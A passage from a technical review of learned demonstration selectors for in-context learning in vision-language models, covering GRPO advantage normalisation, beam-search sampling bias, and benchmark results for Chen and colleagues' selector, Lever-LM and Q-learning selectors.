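| Mean | +3.00, −1.00 | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.33, −1.00 |

PyTorch's variance function divides by $c - 1$ instead of $c$ by default, which would make the variance row three quarters as large.

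The choice of divisor changes how much each query counts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticizes dividing by the standard deviation because it gives questions unequal weights, which the paper calls a difficulty bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a group of eight that splits seven to one, where a small standard deviation inflates the advantages. The one that differs from the other seven gets an advantage with a magnitude of 2.65, compared with 1 in an even split.

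But a lopsided group contains only one such outlier, so the total for the group is more informative. Let $f$ be the fraction of successes in the group. The sum of the positive advantages, divided by $c$, is $f(1-f)$ if the advantages are not normalized, $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$ if they are divided by the standard deviation, and exactly 1 if they are divided by the variance. With the standard deviation, the seven-to-one group therefore still contributes less than the even one, 0.33 against 0.5. This agrees with *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), which proves that with right-or-wrong rewards the size of the update is the standard deviation. Dividing by the variance removes that dependence, so every group with at least one success and one failure contributes equally.

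The training objective for such a mixed group then becomes very simple. If $n$ of the $c$ sets succeed, it is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{\text{successes}} \log \pi_\theta(E_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{c-n} \sum_{\text{failures}} \log \pi_\theta(E_i),$$

the average log-probability of the sets that worked minus that of the sets that didn't.

Davis and Recht worked out what such choices optimise when the groups are large. Without division, training maximises the success rate $J$. Dividing by the standard deviation approximately maximises $\arcsin\sqrt{J}$, and dividing by the variance approximately maximises the log odds, $\log\big(J/(1-J)\big)$. The log odds are steep near 0 and 1, so a query on which 1% of sets work would count about 25 times as much as one on which half work.

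With four sets per query, almost none of this happens. A mixed group favours rare successes strongly, but mixed groups are themselves rare when successes are. If the selector draws the four sets independently, a group is mixed with probability $1 - J^4 - (1-J)^4$, and its average update is $\nabla J / \big(J(1-J)\big)$. Multiplying the two gives

$$\big(4 - 2J(1-J)\big)\, \nabla J.$$

The factor in front varies only between 3.5 and 4, so a query with a 1% success rate counts about 14% more than one with a 50% success rate. With the standard deviation, the factor varies between 1.62 and 1.73. Both versions therefore nearly maximise the plain success rate, and they differ mainly in overall scale, by a factor of a little over 2. AdamW, the optimiser Chen and colleagues use, largely cancels this difference because it adjusts each step to the recent size of the gradients. Replacing the variance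 with the standard deviation would probably change their results very little.

The divisor matters more in larger groups. If we divide by the variance, the 1% query would count 2.2 times as much as the 50% query with nine sets, the other group size in the paper, and 12 times as much with 64. That could help find hidden capabilities, though dividing by the variance gives the same extra weight to a rare failure on an easy query. Dividing by the mean favours only the hard queries.

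### When every set gets the same reward

If all four sets succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the formula gives 0/0. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages zero, so the selector learns nothing from the query. The table shows how often all four outcomes match with independent draws.

| Success rate | Four sets | Nine sets | 64 sets |
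|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.1% | 91.4% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.4% | almost never |
| 90% | 65.6% | 38.7% | 0.1% |

At a 90% success rate, losing about 66% of the groups mostly wastes computation, since the selector has little left to learn there. The loss matters more at a 1% success rate, which is typical of a hidden capability: the model can do the task, but only one demonstration set in a hundred elicits it. Only 3.9% of groups of four then contain a success. Over all ten training passes, the chance of seeing one is just 33%, unless training on other queries raises the success rate in the meantime.

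Average accuracy over a dataset understates how common the problem is. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that variation in difficulty always increases the share of groups without a signal. They trained the language model Qwen3.5-9B on grade-school mathematics with four answers per problem. In one run, 69% of the 800 logged groups gave no signal, compared with the 32% expected from the model's average accuracy.

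OK-VQA may well be similar. Random demonstrations score 61.1 on it, and if we treat that as a 61% success rate on every query, about 16% of groups of four would give no signal. But suppose that 55% of queries succeed with any pair, 33% fail with any pair and the remaining 12% succeed with half of all pairs. The average is still 61%, yet about 90% of groups give no signal. Chen and colleagues do not report the actual share, which would help explain how their training works.

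The simplest remedy is to try more sets per query. Nie and colleagues started from an accuracy of 25.5%, which training raised to 28.4% with groups of four and 81.7% with groups of eight. Another remedy, used in DAPO, is to discard groups whose results are all the same and sample again until the results are mixed. For the 1% query, that would take about 25 groups on average, or roughly 100 runs of the vision-language model.

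Nie and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no extra runs, giving every success an advantage of +1 and every failure −1 regardless of the rest of the group. With four answers per problem, the score averaged 73.8% over seven training runs, ranging from 64.6% to 90.1%. These effects are large, but the starting score of 25.5% is low for a recent model on grade-school problems, and some of the improvement may come from learning to finish answers in the expected format. Nie and colleagues trained the model that gives the answers, not a selector.

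Fixed advantages would probably help a demonstration search less. After four failures, the update lowers the probability of four pairs out of 81 million. Nie and colleagues prove that such updates raise the chance of a future success on average, but a single update mostly reflects which four pairs were sampled. An update can guide the search only if the failures have something in common that the selector can recognise. Davis and Recht point out that policy gradients can't improve a language model without some correct answers, so the selector would have nothing to learn from if no pair in the pool works.

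### Sets from the beam do not match the policy

The gradient derivation and Chen and colleagues' objective both assume that the sets come from $\pi_\theta$, but their beam search appears to break this assumption. Neither the paper nor its supplement discusses the issue, and the argument below is newly derived from the published pseudocode.

The cause is the same double counting that made C-then-D hard to find. The partial set keeps its score, so a first demonstration's probability counts in the draw that puts it into the beam and again in the next draw.

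The four-candidate pool is small enough to check by hand. With two places in the beam, both first draws pick candidate $a$ with probability $p_a^2$, and the finished sets then certainly start with $a$. The beam holds $a$ and some other candidate $b$ with probability $2 p_a p_b$, and each finished set then starts with $a$ with probability $p_a/(p_a + p_b)$. Altogether,

$$P(\text{a finished set starts with } a) = p_a^2 + \sum_{b \neq a} 2\, p_a\, p_b\, \frac{p_a}{p_a + p_b}.$$

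| First demonstration | Probability under the selector | Share of finished sets | Share if its probability counted fully twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 46.8% | 53.3% |
| B | 30% | 31.0% | 30.0% |
| C | 20% | 16.8% | 13.3% |
| D | 10% | 5.4% | 3.3% |

The beam samples A more often than the policy would, and D only about half as often. For A, C and D, the true share is between the selector's probability and the share under full double counting, while B's share barely changes.

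In a realistic pool, the effect is closer to full squaring. If half the candidates in a very large pool are twice as likely as the other half, the selector alone would start 67% of its sets with one of the likelier candidates. This rises to 77% with four places in the beam and 79% with nine, almost the 80% that full squaring would give. With only one place in the beam, there is no distortion.

For the first demonstration, squaring the probabilities is the same as halving the temperature. In a softmax, a candidate's score changes more slowly the less often the search tries it, so the scores of unlikely candidates change more slowly than they should, which works against the purpose of a randomised search. This probably doesn't ruin the training, because the update still favours sets that did better than the others in their group. The distortion is negligible at the start, when the selector's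 probabilities are nearly equal, and grows as they become less equal. The problem doesn't arise if the actual code resets the scores after each draw.

Drawing complete sets independently from the selector would remove the mismatch. Importance weights could instead correct for it, but they may make the estimates noisy. Kool and colleagues noted this problem in 2019 for their stochastic beam search, which needs the weights because drawing sequences without replacement changes their probabilities.

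In *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement*, the same researchers (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) later improved the correction by weighting each item by the probability that it was drawn first, given everything in the sample. If a sample of two from the small pool contains A and C, A's weight is only 57%, even though the selector is twice as likely to pick A as C, because A is already more likely to be in the sample. The resulting gradient is unbiased, and they also derive a baseline that accounts for the dependence between samples. In their three experiments, one of them a toy problem, this was the only estimator consistently among the best, whether the distribution was spread out or concentrated. It would suit demonstration search well because it never runs the vision-language model twice on the same set.

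### A preference loss instead

Chen and colleagues also trained the selector with what they call a preference loss instead of the policy gradient, while keeping the stochastic beam search and one-at-a-time selection. With this version, Qwen-VL scored 62.9 on OK-VQA, compared with 64.7 with the policy gradient. They attribute the difference to unstable optimisation.

They do not define the loss. It may resemble direct preference optimisation, a method they cite elsewhere in the paper, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs. If so, the two versions have more in common than their names suggest. With division by the variance, the policy-gradient objective for a mixed group is the average of

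$$\log \pi_\theta(E^{+}) - \log \pi_\theta(E^{-})$$

over every pair of a successful set $E^{+}$ and a failing set $E^{-}$. It already compares winners with losers. A typical preference loss passes this gap through a curve that flattens out, so pairs that the selector already ranks correctly have little influence. It also needs a success and a failure to compare, so it would learn nothing from unanimous groups either.

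The comparison therefore probably reflects the shape of the loss and how well each version was tuned. The 1.8-point gap is the largest in the ablation table, but it comes from one reported score per version. The preference version still scored 1.8 points above random demonstrations, half the full method's gain.

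## What the trained selector gained on visual question answering

Chen and colleagues tested their selector on four benchmarks, with two demonstrations per prompt. On two of them, it clearly beat every simple rule in the comparison. On the third, it did no better than choosing a pair at random, and the fourth has too few questions to support a firm conclusion.

### The four benchmarks and the VQA score

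OK-VQA is a benchmark of questions that require outside knowledge. Marino and colleagues removed questions whose answers came up too often, because a model could otherwise do well by answering "winter" whenever a photo showed snow.

*Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (Singh, Natarajan and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextVQA, a set of questions that require reading text in a photograph, such as the brand of a processor or the number on a licence plate. People score about 85% on its 5,000 validation questions.

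Blind people created the VizWiz data by taking photos with their phones and recording spoken questions about them. Many of the photos are blurred or miss the object. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that crowd workers judged about 28% of the questions unanswerable. The expected answer for these questions is "unanswerable" or "unsuitable image", so a model that always guesses gets no credit on them.

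*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) showed that language models can answer many visual questions in existing benchmarks without the image, and introduced MMStar to address this flaw. MMStar's 1,500 multiple-choice questions, 250 in each of six categories, were picked by hand from those that at most two of eight language models got right from the text alone. Random guessing scores 24.6%.

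The other three benchmarks accept free-form answers, and people often word the same answer differently. The VQA score therefore compares the model's answer $\hat{a}$ with the answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$ of several human annotators. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the formula, which for a single question is

$$\text{score}(\hat{a}) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \min\Big(1,\ \frac{1}{3} \sum_{j \neq k} \mathbb{1}[\hat{a} = a_j]\Big).$$

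Each term leaves out one annotator and gives full credit if at least three of the others gave the model's answer. TextVQA and VizWiz have ten annotators per question, so an answer scores 0.3 if one of them gave it, 0.6 if two did, 0.9 if three did, and 1 if four or more did. The training reward is stricter, since it is always 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues do not explain which of the human answers an output has to match.

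### Gains with Qwen-VL

The table shows the scores that Chen and colleagues report. The MMStar column is the average of its six categories.

| Model and method | OK-VQA | TextVQA | VizWiz | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL, zero-shot | 57.5 | 65.2 | 32.8 | 35.6 |
| Qwen-VL, random | 61.1 | 67.4 | 40.5 | 35.6 |
| Qwen-VL, similarity | 60.6 | 67.2 | 48.7 | 37.0 |
| Qwen-VL, BM25 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 43.6 | 37.4 |
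| Qwen-VL, learned selector | 64.7 | 67.4 | 53.6 | 38.0 |
| LLaVA, similarity | 22.7 | 33.6 | 19.8 | 34.2 |
| LLaVA, learned selector | 44.3 | 50.1 | 45.6 | 37.9 |

On OK-VQA, the learned selector scores 7.2 points above the zero-shot prompt. A random pair of demonstrations provides half of that gain, and the search adds the other 3.6 points. With 5,046 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two scores is at most about 2 points, so the choice of questions doesn't explain the selector's lead over random pairs. Choosing demonstrations by similarity or BM25 scores slightly lower than choosing them at random.

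On VizWiz, choosing demonstrations by similarity scores 8.2 points above choosing them at random, and the learned selector adds another 4.9. One likely reason similarity helps is that a blurred photo tends to retrieve other blurred photos, whose answers show the model that "unanswerable" is an acceptable reply. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would show how much of the gain comes from this, but Chen and colleagues do not report them.

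On TextVQA, the learned selector and random choice both score 67.4. The model is far below the human score, so it had room to improve. Its training may better explain the tie. *Qwen-VL* (Bai, Bai et al., 2023) lists TextVQA among the model's training datasets, but not OK-VQA or VizWiz. A model already trained on a task probably gains less from two examples of it.

The zero-shot baseline looks fair. Bai and colleagues measured 58.6 on OK-VQA, 63.8 on TextVQA and 35.2 on VizWiz, all within 2.4 points of the table's figures, although their VizWiz score comes from a different part of the dataset.

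Chen and colleagues report an average improvement of 1.6 points over similarity. They average nine columns, six of which are MMStar categories, so a category with about 75 test questions counts as much as all of OK-VQA. If each benchmark had equal weight, the improvement would be about 2.5 points.

The comparison also lacks a baseline that searches. An obvious one would try a few hundred pairs on the training questions and use the best pair for every query. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain depends on choosing new demonstrations for each query. The supplement by Chen and colleagues discusses earlier learned selectors for text-only models, but the experiments include none.

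### Larger gains with LLaVA

With LLaVA, the trained selector nearly doubles the similarity rule's score on OK-VQA, more than doubles it on VizWiz, and raises the average across the nine columns from 31.3 to 40.8. Chen and colleagues conclude that their method helps weaker models more.

That may be true, but the table has no zero-shot or random row for LLaVA. A score of 22.7 on OK-VQA is very low, and the similar demonstrations may be responsible. If two extra images and questions confuse LLaVA, its zero-shot score could be well above 22.7, and much of the apparent gain would come from avoiding harmful demonstrations. The selector might even do worse than no demonstrations. The zero-shot row is the most important one for learning what LLaVA can do, and running that test would have taken little compute.

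The gains are also larger on the three benchmarks with free-form answers, at 16.5 to 25.8 points, than on MMStar, where the model only has to pick an option and the average gain is 3.7 points. This suggests that the answer format accounts for part of the improvement.

### MMStar has too few questions per category

MMStar has no official training set, so Chen and colleagues split it 7:3. That leaves 450 questions for testing, or about 75 per category. The next table shows the results for Qwen-VL, along with the scores for random guessing from *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*

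| Category | Guessing | Zero-shot | Random | Similarity | BM25 | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse perception | 23.7 | 52.0 | 57.2 | 57.2 | 59.8 | 56.8 |
| Fine-grained perception | 24.5 | 37.6 | 33.9 | 31.4 | 34.1 | 36.2 |
| Instance reasoning | 25.3 | 47.6 | 46.7 | 47.2 | 51.1 | 46.6 |
| Logical reasoning | 24.3 | 25.3 | 26.6 | 32.8 | 30.6 | 34.1 |
| Science and technology | 24.8 | 17.9 | 20.5 | 26.2 | 23.6 | 24.9 |
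| Mathematics | 25.1 | 33.2 | 28.8 | 27.1 | 24.9 | 29.3 |

The learned selector scores highest only on logical reasoning. BM25, which ignores the images, beats it on coarse perception and instance reasoning. The zero-shot prompt beats it on fine-grained perception and mathematics.

Chen and colleagues suggest that similar demonstrations work best for coarse perception and instance reasoning, and that their training method is unstable at learning such a fixed rule. But similarity is ahead of the learned selector by only 0.4 and 0.6 points in these categories, less than the value of a single question. For a score $p$ on $n$ questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

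$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $n = 75$, the margin of error is 11.3 points for a score of 50% and 9.8 points for a score of 25%. Comparing two methods on the same questions can reduce the noise, but if the methods disagree on a fifth of the questions, the margin on their difference is still about 10 points. Every gap between the learned selector and another method in the table is smaller than that. Even over all 450 questions, the selector's lead of 2.4 points (about eleven questions) over the zero-shot prompt is within the margin of error.

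The largest gains also start from very low scores. In science and technology, the selector improves on the zero-shot prompt by 7 points, but this only brings the model up to random guessing. A score below that level often means that some replies don't name any of the options.

Random choice scores 46.7 on instance reasoning and the learned selector scores 46.6. With 75 questions, each answer is worth 1.33 points, so single runs on the same questions could not differ by only 0.1 points. They couldn't even with all 250 questions in the category. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but the scores may be averages over several runs, or the methods may have answered different questions. Averaging over runs would not remove the error from using so few questions.

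For mathematics, Chen and colleagues argue that a small change to a problem can require a completely different solution, so a related problem with a different structure misleads the model. In their example, the model must find the maximum value of $y$. It correctly answers 5 with a random pair, but answers 2 with either the learned pair or the similar pair.

This explanation is plausible for that one question, but it doesn't fit the whole column. Random demonstrations also score 4.4 points below the zero-shot prompt, and only about one in six random examples from MMStar would be a mathematics problem. The learned selector scores highest among the methods that use demonstrations. The differences amount to a few questions and may be due to chance.

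### Which demonstrations the selector chose

The analysis of the selector's choices uses OK-VQA, where the gain is more reliable. The selector tends to pick a dissimilar example first and a similar one second, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a strategy that balances similarity with diversity.

Reversing the order of the similarity rule's pairs raised its score from 60.63 to 60.92, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the more similar example ending up next to the query. But the learned selector usually puts the more similar example there already, so reversing its pairs should have lowered its score, which barely changed. The 0.29-point change for the similarity rule is about 15 questions out of 5,046 and is probably noise. If order matters so little, the useful part of the selector's strategy is pairing a similar example with a less similar one.

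Individual cases give some idea of why a distant example could help. In one query, the image shows a medical setting and the question is why someone would need to be there. Given two similar demonstrations, the model answered "hospital", which is a place rather than a reason. It answered "sick" when given the pair chosen by the trained selector. Chen and colleagues say the selector's examples had little to do with the query's subject but had similarly structured questions. A random pair also led to "sick", so the difference seems to come more from a problem with the similar pair than from any special quality of the selector's pair.

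In another case, the query asks what was happening in a photo. The model answered "race" with the learned pair and "running" with the similar pair. Chen and colleagues accept both as correct but consider "race" closer to what the question asks. The demonstrations seem to have changed which correct answer the model gave, without improving its understanding of the picture. The cases are hand-picked, so they can't show how often either kind of change occurs.

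A controlled test would be more convincing. For example, Chen and colleagues could have paired each query's nearest neighbour with a random distant example and measured how much of the 4.1-point gain over similarity remained. If most of it had, a simple rule could replace the trained selector.

### Moving a selector to another dataset

An evaluator would like to train a selector once and use it on new tasks. In the supplement, Chen and colleagues tested each of their four selectors on all four benchmarks. The selectors scored lower on datasets they had not been trained on, especially VizWiz and MMStar, and their advantage over similarity-based selection shrank. Chen and colleagues suggest that a selector for general use would need more varied training data.

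Detailed figures are available only for MMStar. The selector trained on MMStar itself has the same scores as the LLaVA results in the main paper, so the other scores presumably come from LLaVA too.

| Selector trained on | Coarse perception | Fine-grained perception | Instance reasoning | Logical reasoning | Science and technology | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 50.4 | 28.4 | 43.6 | 25.2 | 19.6 | 28.8 | 32.7 |
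| TextVQA | 48.0 | 34.0 | 46.0 | 25.2 | 20.8 | 28.0 | 33.7 |
| VizWiz | 50.8 | 34.0 | 43.6 | 23.6 | 18.8 | 28.0 | 33.1 |
| MMStar | 54.6 | 38.0 | 49.8 | 36.7 | 20.1 | 28.4 | 37.9 |

All three transferred selectors average slightly less than the 34.2 that similarity-based selection scored with MMStar's own examples. The largest loss is in logical reasoning, where they score about the same as random guessing.

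Chen and colleagues see some evidence of transfer in the middle of the table. They argue that TextVQA and VizWiz train attention to visual detail, which helps with fine-grained perception and instance reasoning. The selectors trained on these datasets score 5.6 points higher than the OK-VQA selector on fine-grained perception. But the VizWiz selector scores the same as the OK-VQA selector on instance reasoning, so only the TextVQA result supports that part of the claim.

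The comparison may be unfair, because the transferred selectors were probably tested on all 1,500 questions and the MMStar selector only on the 450 left after training. Every score in the first three rows is a multiple of 0.4, as expected with 250 questions per category, but the scores in the last row are not.

The test may also have changed the candidate pool along with the selector. That is the obvious explanation for why scores also fell for similarity-based selection, as Chen and colleagues report, even though it has no weights to transfer. An MMStar query would then receive OK-VQA demonstrations, which have short free-form answers instead of lettered options. Even a perfect selector could do poorly with such a pool. Giving the transferred selector candidates from the new dataset would show whether its way of choosing carries over.

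### Tuning, repeated runs and newer models

Chen and colleagues say they report results on the official validation sets. But Marino and colleagues split OK-VQA into only training and test questions, so the "validation set" must be the test questions, which also seem to have been used for tuning. MMStar has the same problem if any settings were chosen on its 450 held-out questions.

The paper does not report how much any score varies across repeated training runs. For OK-VQA, the reduced versions of the selector provide a rough check because each was trained separately, and even the weakest beat every simple rule. The advantage on OK-VQA is therefore unlikely to come from one lucky run or from tuning alone, although it may be smaller than the headline figure. No such check exists for VizWiz or any of the LLaVA results.

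Both models date from 2023, and Qwen-VL has just under 10 billion parameters. Newer models may need less help with the expected form of an answer, so they would gain less from any demonstrations. However, Wang and colleagues saw large gains from random demonstrations with a much newer Qwen model on pictures that contradict its training priors. They did not test whether a trained selector would improve on random choice.

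## Other learned selectors: imitation and value learning

A selector trained with a policy gradient learns nothing about a query until it happens to draw a set of demonstrations that works. Researchers have tried two alternatives. One is to run a thorough search beforehand and train the selector to imitate the results. The other is to train a network to predict how much each further demonstration will help, then pick the candidate with the highest prediction.

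### Building a dataset to imitate

A search that uses the vision-language model can produce the labels that human annotators can't. Yang, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Lever LM*, built a training set this way for visual question answering and image captioning:

1. Pick 5,000 training examples to serve as practice queries.
2. For each query, draw 64 candidates at random from the rest of the training data.
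3. Put each candidate by itself before the query, score the prompt, and keep the best five.
4. Extend each of the five by each of the 63 remaining candidates, score all 315 pairs, and keep the best five.

This is ordinary beam search with a beam width of 5, and it gives 25,000 examples of a query with a good pair. The score is the probability that the frozen vision-language model assigns to the correct answer $y$, one token at a time:

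$$I(E) = \prod_t P\big(y^{(t)} \mid E,\, q,\, y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(t-1)}\big).$$

Yang and colleagues chose this over right-or-wrong scoring because many candidates might turn a wrong answer into a right one, and accuracy would score them all the same. The probability also helps when every candidate fails. Suppose a demonstration raises the probability of "3" for the three-legged peacock from 2% to 10%. The model still answers "2", so a right-or-wrong reward stays at 0, but the probability score rises, and the search can build on that improvement. However, the method needs token probabilities, which many APIs don't provide.

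Like other beam searches, this one can also miss two candidates that would work well together, because it never tests a pair if neither ranks in the top five by itself.

Lever-LM, the selector trained on these pairs, is a small language model whose vocabulary consists of demonstrations instead of words. Given the query, it predicts the first demonstration, then the second. Training maximises the log-probability of the pairs that the search found. This resembles a policy-gradient update in which every set is a success, so the selector gets no examples of pairs to avoid.

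Lever-LM represents each candidate as the sum of its image embedding, its text embedding and a learned vector specific to that candidate. The model has 67 million parameters, and adding or removing a transformer layer changes the total by only about 3 million, so most of the parameters are probably in these learned vectors. If so, the selector partly memorises individual candidates and would need further training for a new pool.

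### What imitation gained

The table gives results for two open-weight models with 9 billion parameters each. The question-answering scores are accuracies on VQAv2, a general benchmark. The captioning scores use CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people.

| Model and task | Demonstrations | Random | Similar images | Lever-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, questions | 2 | 45.9 | 47.5 | 50.8 |
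| OpenFlamingo, questions | 8 | 51.4 | 53.6 | 53.0 |
| IDEFICS, questions | 2 | 53.2 | 53.3 | 54.0 |
| IDEFICS, questions | 8 | 54.5 | 54.9 | 55.3 |
| OpenFlamingo, captions | 2 | 83.0 | 84.9 | 88.6 |
| OpenFlamingo, captions | 8 | 97.4 | 101.0 | 99.4 |
| IDEFICS, captions | 2 | 96.3 | 83.3 | 100.5 |
| IDEFICS, captions | 8 | 105.2 | 99.7 | 107.3 |

With two demonstrations, Lever-LM beats both simple rules on both models, but its lead on question answering is 3.4 points with OpenFlamingo and only 0.7 with IDEFICS. Its lead also shrinks in longer prompts, and with eight demonstrations OpenFlamingo does better when they are chosen by image similarity than when Lever-LM chooses them.

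One reason may be that Lever-LM learned only from pairs of demonstrations. However, training it on sequences of four lowered its OpenFlamingo accuracy on questions from 51.3 to 49.9, even with twice as many practice queries. These figures are averages over prompts with one to eight demonstrations. Yang and colleagues suspect that the search makes some poor choices, and that longer sequences teach the selector more of them.

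The choice of the 64 candidates also affected accuracy, which averaged 51.3 with random candidates, 50.2 with candidates that had similar images, and 48.2 with candidates that had similar questions. When the candidates are nearly identical, the search has few distinct examples to combine.

By question type, the largest gain was on counting, where accuracy rose from 15.9% with random demonstrations to 29.8%. This would fit the leg-counting results, but the breakdown by question type does not match the main table. The breakdown lists IDEFICS at 58.3% on yes-or-no questions and below 35% on all other types, so at least 84% of the questions would have to be yes-or-no for the average to reach the reported 54.4. The counting gain may be real, but it needs to be measured again.

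### Rewarding each added demonstration

The value-learning approach began with text. Zhang, Feng and Tan (2022), in *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, treated choosing demonstrations as a Markov decision process, a standard model of making choices in sequence. The state is the prompt so far, an action adds one demonstration, and the reward is the change in accuracy. The rewards add up to the total improvement over the zero-shot prompt, so maximising their sum also maximises the final accuracy.

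The selector was trained on GPT-2, a small language model, to choose four demonstrations for a whole text-classification task rather than for each query. Average accuracy on four tasks rose from 59.6% with random demonstrations to 71.4%. The gain shrank when the same selector was used with GPT-3. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points on Ada, the smallest version tested, and fell by 1.6 points on the larger Babbage. Results on Curie, which is larger still, were mixed and came from a single set of demonstrations.

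Zhang and colleagues suggest that selection matters less for larger models because of their emerging capabilities. But they never trained a selector on GPT-3 because of the cost, so the reduced benefit may come from the change of model and have little to do with size.

*RetICL* (Scarlatos and Lan, 2023) also selects examples one at a time, but returns to a policy gradient, training with PPO on mathematics and science questions. For a comparison close to value learning, Scarlatos and Lan trained a similar network to predict whether a prompt would succeed, using 20 randomly chosen prompts per question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this network reached 64.8%, close to RetICL's 66.1%. On TabMWP, where the problems come with tables, it reached 77.2% against RetICL's 88.6%. Scarlatos and Lan attribute the gap on TabMWP to random prompts covering too little of the search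 space. On the same dataset, RetICL tended to pick a seemingly unrelated example first and one with similar reasoning second, much like the pattern Chen and colleagues found on OK-VQA.

Lee and colleagues brought the decision process to images. Their tasks ask for a number, such as a person's age, so the score can be the size of the error instead of right or wrong. If $\hat{y}_t$ is the model's answer with $t$ demonstrations and $y$ is the correct one, then the reward for the $t$-th demonstration is the drop in error, up to a scaling factor:

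$$r_t = |\hat{y}_{t-1} - y| - |\hat{y}_t - y|.$$

For example, if the model guesses the age of an 8-year-old in a photograph as 14 with one demonstration, 11 with two and 12 with three, the second demonstration earns a reward of 3 and the third earns −1. A policy gradient like that of Chen and colleagues would give every demonstration in the set the same credit. Computing separate rewards requires an extra run of the model after each demonstration is added.

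### Learning the value of a choice

The immediate reward is not enough, because a demonstration may become useful only when a later one joins it. Q-learning therefore estimates $Q(s, a)$, the total future reward from choosing candidate $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well afterwards. If the choice leads to state $s'$, the estimate should satisfy

$$Q(s, a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, 0.99 in this case. Training repeatedly moves the left side towards the right. If the parrot brings no improvement but makes the five-legged dog much more useful, the dog's expected reward flows back into the parrot's value.

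Lee and colleagues use a duelling Q-network, which splits the estimate into two parts:

$$Q(s, a) = V(s) + \Big( A(s, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{a'} A(s, a') \Big).$$

$V(s)$ is the value of the state, and $A(s,a)$ is the advantage of one candidate over the others. (In the policy gradient, the advantage compared whole sets.) Computing a separate output for every candidate would be slow, and the network would learn nothing about one picture from a near-identical one. Instead, the network outputs a vector $u_s$ and takes its cosine with each candidate's image embedding $e_a$:

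$$A(s, a) = \cos(u_s, e_a).$$

$V(s)$ and the mean are the same for all candidates, so the best choice is the one whose embedding is closest to $u_s$. The selector is therefore still a nearest-neighbour search, but around a learned point that moves after each pick, as in the decoder of Chen and colleagues. An approximate search index finds the 200 closest candidates without scanning the whole pool of up to 20,000 images.

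The selector explores with an epsilon-greedy rule. With probability $\epsilon$ it picks one of the 200 candidates at random, and otherwise it takes the best. Random picks therefore come only from the region around $u_s$, often about 1% of the pool. According to the supplement, $\epsilon$ decays from 0.9 to 0.05 over 100,000 steps, but training lasts only 16,000. If both figures are right, the selector still picks at random more than half the time when training ends.

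Q-learning can still work despite this, because it can learn from choices that the selector would not make itself. It can also reuse old results. The program stores every outcome in a buffer and draws batches of 32 from it, whereas Chen and colleagues make one update from each group of sets and then discard the group.

### One set for every query

Lee and colleagues first tried a network that took the query's embedding and the chosen demonstrations as one sequence. It learned to select the same demonstrations for every query, a failure they call policy collapse. This probably happened because demonstrations that help a little on every query earn reward more often than those that suit a particular face, which makes the general pattern easier to learn.

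Their remedy was to make the query the backbone of the network. In each layer, the query's vector $x$ looks up information in the demonstrations $M$ and adds it to itself:

$$x' = x + \operatorname{attention}(x, M).$$

A small feedforward network then processes the result. The program computes $V$ and $u_s$ from the final vector, which is an updated version of the query, so the selector can't easily ignore the query. The new design selected different demonstrations for different queries. Its average error in guessing ages was lower than the collapsed design's with four demonstrations (6.27 years against 7.01) and with sixteen (6.64 against 7.74), but higher with eight (7.05 against 6.42).

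Other selectors have also collapsed to a few examples. Scarlatos and Lan counted how many distinct examples each method used over a whole test set. PromptPG, an earlier policy-gradient selector, used between two and eight. RetICL used 407 on TabMWP, helped by an entropy bonus, which rewards the selector for spreading probability over many candidates. In a smaller training run, removing the bonus reduced the number of distinct examples from 159 to 15 and accuracy from 87.3% to 79.9%.

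On GSM8K, however, a variant of RetICL that used only three distinct examples scored 66.3%, slightly more than the full version, which used 97. Lever-LM also collapsed to fixed sequences when Yang and colleagues trained it with a high learning rate and updated the CLIP image and text encoders. On captioning with OpenFlamingo, the better of two fixed sequences averaged 96.8, compared with 92.5 for choosing examples for each query and at most 80.7 for three random fixed sequences. Fixed sequences did worse on question answering, where one scored 50.9 and the other 47.8, just below random selection.

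Collapse is therefore a problem only if queries need different demonstrations, and on some tasks a good fixed set seems to be enough. This makes it more important that Chen and colleagues did not include a baseline that uses the best single pair for all queries.

### Factual tasks and matters of taste

Lee and colleagues tested their selector with Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, on five datasets. The table shows mean absolute error, so lower is better.

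| Dataset and task | Zero-shot | Neighbours, 4 | Learned, 4 | Neighbours, 16 | Learned, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, age in years | 6.10 | 7.27 | 6.27 | 7.60 | 6.64 |
| KonIQ-10k, quality of ordinary photos | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| KADID-10k, quality of distorted photos | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| AVA, beauty of photos | 1.32 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| SCUT-FBP5500, attractiveness of faces | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.75 |

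The learned selector beats nearest neighbours on the first three tasks, which Lee and colleagues class as factual, but does worse on the two that depend on taste. They argue that factual tasks need examples from across the whole range, while tasks that depend on taste need only a few similar pictures for comparison.

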